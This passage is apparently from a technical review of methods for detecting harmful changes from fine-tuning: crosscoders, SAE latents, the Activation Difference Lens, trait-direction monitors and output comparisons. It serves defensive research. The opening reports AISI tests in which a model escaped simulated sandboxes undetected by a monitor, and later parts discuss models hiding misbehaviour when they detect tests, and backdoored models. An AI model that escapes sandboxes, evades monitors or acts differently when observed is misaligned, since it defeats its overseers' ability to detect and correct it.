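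Monitoring only a model's actions has limits too. AISI asked models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without alerting the monitor in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of theirs. The Mythos model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

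AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

These results make another source of evidence more valuable, but they don't show that comparing latents can provide it. Test awareness could affect the comparison too, because a model that suppresses a bad character when it detects a test may also activate that character's latent less on test prompts. Running both versions of the model on the same transcripts of ordinary use would reduce this problem, because the latent could become more active on text that doesn't look like a test, even if the model doesn't misbehave when tested.

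### How much work a long list creates

An alarm takes little work to check because it gives one number per latent for each new model. An open-ended search takes far more work because, as Anthropic warns, it involves thousands of latents, most of them irrelevant.

Suppose a comparison flags 5,000 latents, ten of which matter, and a reviewer needs five minutes to read examples of each. Reading the whole list takes about 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks. If $N$ latents are in random order and $m$ of them matter, the average position of the first relevant one is

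$$\frac{N+1}{m+1} = \frac{5001}{11} \approx 455,$$

which takes about 38 hours to reach. If only one latent matters, the average rises to 2,501 latents and 208 hours.

A language model can do the first review of the latents. Suppose it correctly flags eight of the ten relevant latents and wrongly flags 4% of the others. The 4% figure is the share of random latents that Claude judged relevant in most of Bricken and colleagues' backdoor tests.

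| Stage | Latents on the list | Relevant latents | Share relevant | Human reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the comparison | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% | 417 hours |
| After a language model's review | 208 | 8 | 3.8% | 17 hours |

The second list is manageable, but more than 96% of it is still irrelevant. The assumed error rate is plausible. Claude flagged 4.9% of Qwen's dedicated latents in Jiralerspong and Bricken's review. That review used different criteria from Bricken and colleagues, but 4.9% is close to the rate for random latents, which suggests that many of the flagged latents could be irrelevant.

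Steering can shorten the list further without much human work. Testing each of 208 latents on 44 questions, with one answer per question, takes 9,152 answers, while the two rounds of steering in Wang and colleagues' search took about 70,000. A language model can easily generate and grade that many answers. It is harder to decide what to ask and what counts as a bad change when nobody knows what the problem is.

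The review also discards two of the ten relevant latents in this example, and these may be the most important. A latent labelled "sarcasm in fiction" is easier to discard than one with an obviously sinister description. Lowering the threshold would keep more of these latents but make the list longer.

The comparison can also miss latents. Anthropic found Llama's latent for American exceptionalism in four of five tests. If each run has an independent 80% chance of finding a latent, at least one of two runs will find it 96% of the time. But the second run produces another list of thousands of latents, and someone has to work out which were already on the first.

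## Comparison with methods that need no dictionary

Training a dictionary and reading through thousands of latents is worthwhile only if simpler comparisons would miss something. Without a dictionary, researchers can examine the average difference between two models' activations, track a few activation directions chosen in advance, or compare what the models write.

### The Activation Difference Lens

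Julian Minder and Clément Dumas, who had helped uncover the false latents in crosscoders, later worked on the Activation Difference Lens, a method that needs much less compute. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions, they computed $\bar\delta$, the shift in middle-layer activations between the two models, averaged across passages. Averaging mostly cancels differences that vary from passage to passage but preserves a shift that is the same in all of them. If the varying part has a typical size of 10, averaging over 10,000 independent passages reduces it to about $10/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.1$, so a constant shift of size 1 stands out.

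The researchers used two methods to turn each average into words. The logit lens applies the model's output step to the vector, as if it were the final activation, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Patchscope inserts a multiple of the vector into a prompt of repeated word pairs, so that the model continues with a word for what the vector represents. The researchers also steered the fine-tuned model with the vector while it answered 20 unrelated prompts.

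In a Qwen model fine-tuned to love cats, the Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with something about cat coffee. Across the kinds of model organism, 20–80% of the top 20 tokens at the most informative position were relevant to the fine-tuning.

### How well an agent could guess the training objective

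Minder, Slocum and colleagues measured how useful these results are by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asking it to work out what the model had been trained to do. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Agents without the lens received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. Another language model graded each guess from 1 to 5.

The test covered 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on false facts, six on bad advice, six to avoid revealing a particular word, and one to express a love of cats.

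| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 required little. For a false-fact model, the agent only had to name the topic, such as cake baking. For a bad-advice model, it had to name the subject or recognise that the advice was bad. A developer already knows the subject of its own fine-tuning, so the 91% is stronger evidence of the lens's value to an outside auditor than of its ability to find side effects. Only the higher grades required the agent to notice general misalignment. Without sending any prompts, the agent reliably detected misaligned training data or odd behaviour in three of the six bad-advice models.

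In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reran the lens on three bad-advice versions of Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with two methods that describe activations in sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models, one trained to describe an activation and the other to rebuild the activation from the description. The table gives the average grades.

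| Training data | Lens | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Agent with five prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The lens did best on average, even though it needs no training. The autoencoder's descriptions usually began with a genre, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the fine-tuning subject only in passing, so the agent often mistook the genre for the main change.

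### Why narrow fine-tuning leaves such strong traces

Minder, Slocum and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, whatever the text in front of it. To test this, they replaced the part of each fine-tuned activation that lay along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's part:

$$\tilde{x}' = x' + \frac{\bar\delta \cdot (x - x')}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}\,\bar\delta .$$

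This made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training documents, as expected if the shift helps predict them. It also made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text. The Gemma model got slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect, so that result is inconclusive.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 false-fact documents weakened them substantially. With equal numbers of both, no agent's average grade exceeded 2. The extra text also made models learn the false facts less well, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B.

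Broad fine-tuning left much weaker traces. The researchers found little or no readable trace of chat tuning, and a partly readable one in image-and-text models adapted to a specialised field. The agent did about as well when it compared a base model with a chat model that had then learned false facts as when it compared the chat model before and after learning them, so a short period of narrow training had left a clearer trace than all the chat training before it.

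### What this means for model organisms

Most of the detection results in the earlier sections come from narrow fine-tunes like these. Delta-Crosscoder's ten organisms belong to the same four kinds as the lens's 33. A method that succeeds on them might still miss a harmful change from broad training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how to evaluate explanations of model behaviour, says it is unclear whether gains measured on implanted behaviours transfer to natural ones.

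One earlier result depends less on narrow data. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4o, the toxic persona latent became more active even when 95% of the training examples were harmless. But those harmless examples covered the same subject as the bad ones, so the training data was still narrow.

Adding unrelated data may not be enough to make a model organism realistic. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirk was still much easier to detect from some models' activations than from others'.

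Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to detect in two of eight comparisons using activation oracles, easier in two, and about as easy in four. This contradicts the steady decline in detectability in the lens experiments. However, one of the unrelated datasets contained many duplicates, which may have limited how much it diluted the training.

Two other changes more consistently made quirks harder to detect. One was building the quirk into the model's original preference training instead of adding it afterwards. The other was training a student model, with a different base model, on the answers of a model that already had the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these student models, compared with 41.1% in directly trained ones. The team also tried SAEs but found so little valid signal that it left them out of the main results.

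Unrealistic training can make a method look worse as well as better. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of these small models. The logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Poor fine-tuning may therefore damage a model in ways that hide the behaviour researchers are looking for.

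They recommend against adding chat data arbitrarily and suggest averaging the fine-tuned parameters with the original ones instead. They also use the Activation Difference Lens to check how realistic a model organism is, treating it as more natural when fewer of the lens's tokens point to the training objective.

### Delta-Crosscoder against the lens

*Delta-Crosscoder*, the crosscoder design that reserves most of its latents for differences, is the only dictionary method in these studies that was compared directly with the lens. GPT-5.2 received the five passages that most activated a latent, one answer steered towards the latent and one steered away from it. It then inferred the training objective, and its answer was scored from 1 to 5 under the lens study's rubric.

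Both methods scored 5 on the secret word. The scores were similar for emergent misalignment and false facts, while the lens did better on the preference for cats.

The comparison favoured the lens in some ways. The Delta-Crosscoder team used the lens's best published score for each task because the lens study had not published detailed scores, which left the team without averages to use. The lens's agent could also question the models, whereas GPT-5.2 saw only fixed material.

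The comparison also favoured Delta-Crosscoder in other ways. The researchers supplied latents they had already identified as relevant, so GPT-5.2 did not have to search a dictionary. By default, they also included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text. The passages that most activated the cat latent contained cat-related words, as well as number patterns that closely matched those used in fine-tuning. If these passages came from the training data, GPT-5.2 was seeing some of the fine-tuning content it was supposed to infer, whereas the lens used only unrelated web text.

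The researchers say Delta-Crosscoder requires less analysis because no agent has to question the model. But the lens needs activations from only 50,000 tokens per model, while Delta-Crosscoder trained on about 200 million, or 4,000 times as many. A similar score with that much more data is a weak argument for the dictionary when the aim is only to identify the fine-tuning subject.

### Following chosen directions during fine-tuning

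When developers know what kind of change they fear, they can measure it along a few fixed directions. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* does this with honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the researchers gave the original model instructions that expressed or contradicted it, and used the difference between the average activations as the direction $d_t$. During fine-tuning, they measured how far the average activation on neutral prompts had moved along each direction:

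$$\Delta s_t = (\bar{x}' - \bar{x}) \cdot d_t .$$

A statistical model predicted the misalignment rate from the seven numbers, and the monitor raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%. The team calibrated it on four datasets and tested it on three others, using 468 checkpoints from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The measured misalignment rate was above 6% at 217 of those checkpoints.

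| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Length of the average activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE latents | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The SAE result is not a fair test of what dictionaries can do, because this SAE had only 256 latents. That is fewer than the 3,584 or 4,096 entries in the activations, and Wang and colleagues' dictionary had 2.1 million latents. The length of the activation shift did better than the SAE on both measures, which suggests the small dictionary discarded useful information.

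The results also depended on the statistical model. When a simple linear model replaced the random forest, which combines many decision trees, detection with the seven trait directions missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones.

The monitor distinguished harmful training from training in general. The researchers fine-tuned some models on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports and others on safe answers to the same questions. The monitor missed 6.2% of the checkpoints trained on dangerous answers and wrongly flagged 0.9% of those trained on safe ones, even though safe training also changed the activations considerably.

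The monitor rarely gave advance warning, though. Across 24 dangerous runs, the first alarm came before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The monitor is therefore mainly a low-compute way to decide when to run behavioural tests.

Calibrating the monitor requires examples of harmful fine-tuning. When the team left the three bad-advice datasets out of calibration, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out the extreme-sports data, it missed 68%. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint without recalibration and 16.4% after recalibration. Because the monitor predicts only misalignment, it would not detect that a model had acquired false beliefs about baking.

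### Comparing what the models write

The simplest option is to give both models the same prompts and have a language model describe how their answers differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 real user prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between each pair of answers. The researchers grouped similar differences, and Gemini summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the fine-tuned model writes shorter answers".

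They compared this with an SAE method that also works on the answers. The SAE method runs both models' answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and looks for latents that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. It uses a dictionary but doesn't examine the internals of either model being compared, so the results don't show how crosscoders would do.

A language model checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the described behaviour appears, and accuracy is the share of those cases in which it is stronger in the model the hypothesis predicted. On a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice. The language-model method's description had 100% accuracy but only 3.4% frequency, while the SAE method's closest description had 96.5% accuracy and 17.2% frequency.

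Only the language-model method detected that the fine-tuned model's average answer length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68. The SAE method more often described low-level details. For example, when a new version of Gemini began to use more tables, the SAE method reported an increase in pipe and hyphen characters. The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency overall.

Both failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was female. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to reveal the assumption, and on those the fine-tuned model did not assume a female user significantly more often than the original did. More direct questions, such as what to wear to a wedding, did reveal it. An output comparison can miss a change that its prompts don't trigger, just as an ordinary test missed the misalignment tied to fishing. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals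 might have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several dictionary-free methods on backdoored versions of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. Comparing output probabilities on ordinary text worked as well as any other method on the standard backdoors. But that method and the Activation Difference Lens both rely on the backdoor having some effect on how the model processes ordinary text, and they largely failed when it had none. Comparing the models' parameters still worked in those cases, but missed backdoors hidden in other ways.

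Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. As with stage-wise diffing, a method can respond to the words in the fine-tuning data without detecting the backdoor.

### When a dictionary is worth the cost

Researchers can use a dictionary without a prior idea of what has changed, which is an advantage over monitoring chosen traits. The lens and output comparisons share this advantage, but a dictionary also separates the change into parts. In a model trained on bad advice, Delta-Crosscoder found one latent for toxic behaviour and another for refusals, which researchers could test separately. The lens combines everything that changed at a position into one vector, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues expect it to work less well when fine-tuning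 covers several distinct concepts.

A latent also comes with passages that show when it is active. The lens shows what has changed on average, but not on which prompts the change appears, and averaging can hide a concept that appears on very few tokens. A dictionary could give that concept its own latent if the training text includes enough about it.

However, crosscoders take hours of GPU time to train, can create false differences, and leave out much of what affects behaviour. A fixed dictionary avoids retraining but may not give interpretable results. Dumas and colleagues could not interpret the chat-specific latents they found in an SAE trained on Gemma's base model. They suggest that the base and chat models may differ too much for this method, or that they needed to filter the latents by causal effect, as Wang and colleagues had done.

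Explained variance, the usual measure of a dictionary's quality, is also a poor guide to its value for this task. Dumas and colleagues' SAE trained on activation differences explained 82% of the variance in its input, while an SAE trained on the chat model alone explained 91%. But the difference SAE's chat-specific latents restored far more of the chat model's behaviour. Some of the activation difference between the models seems to be noise with no effect on behaviour, which a dictionary can omit without losing anything useful.
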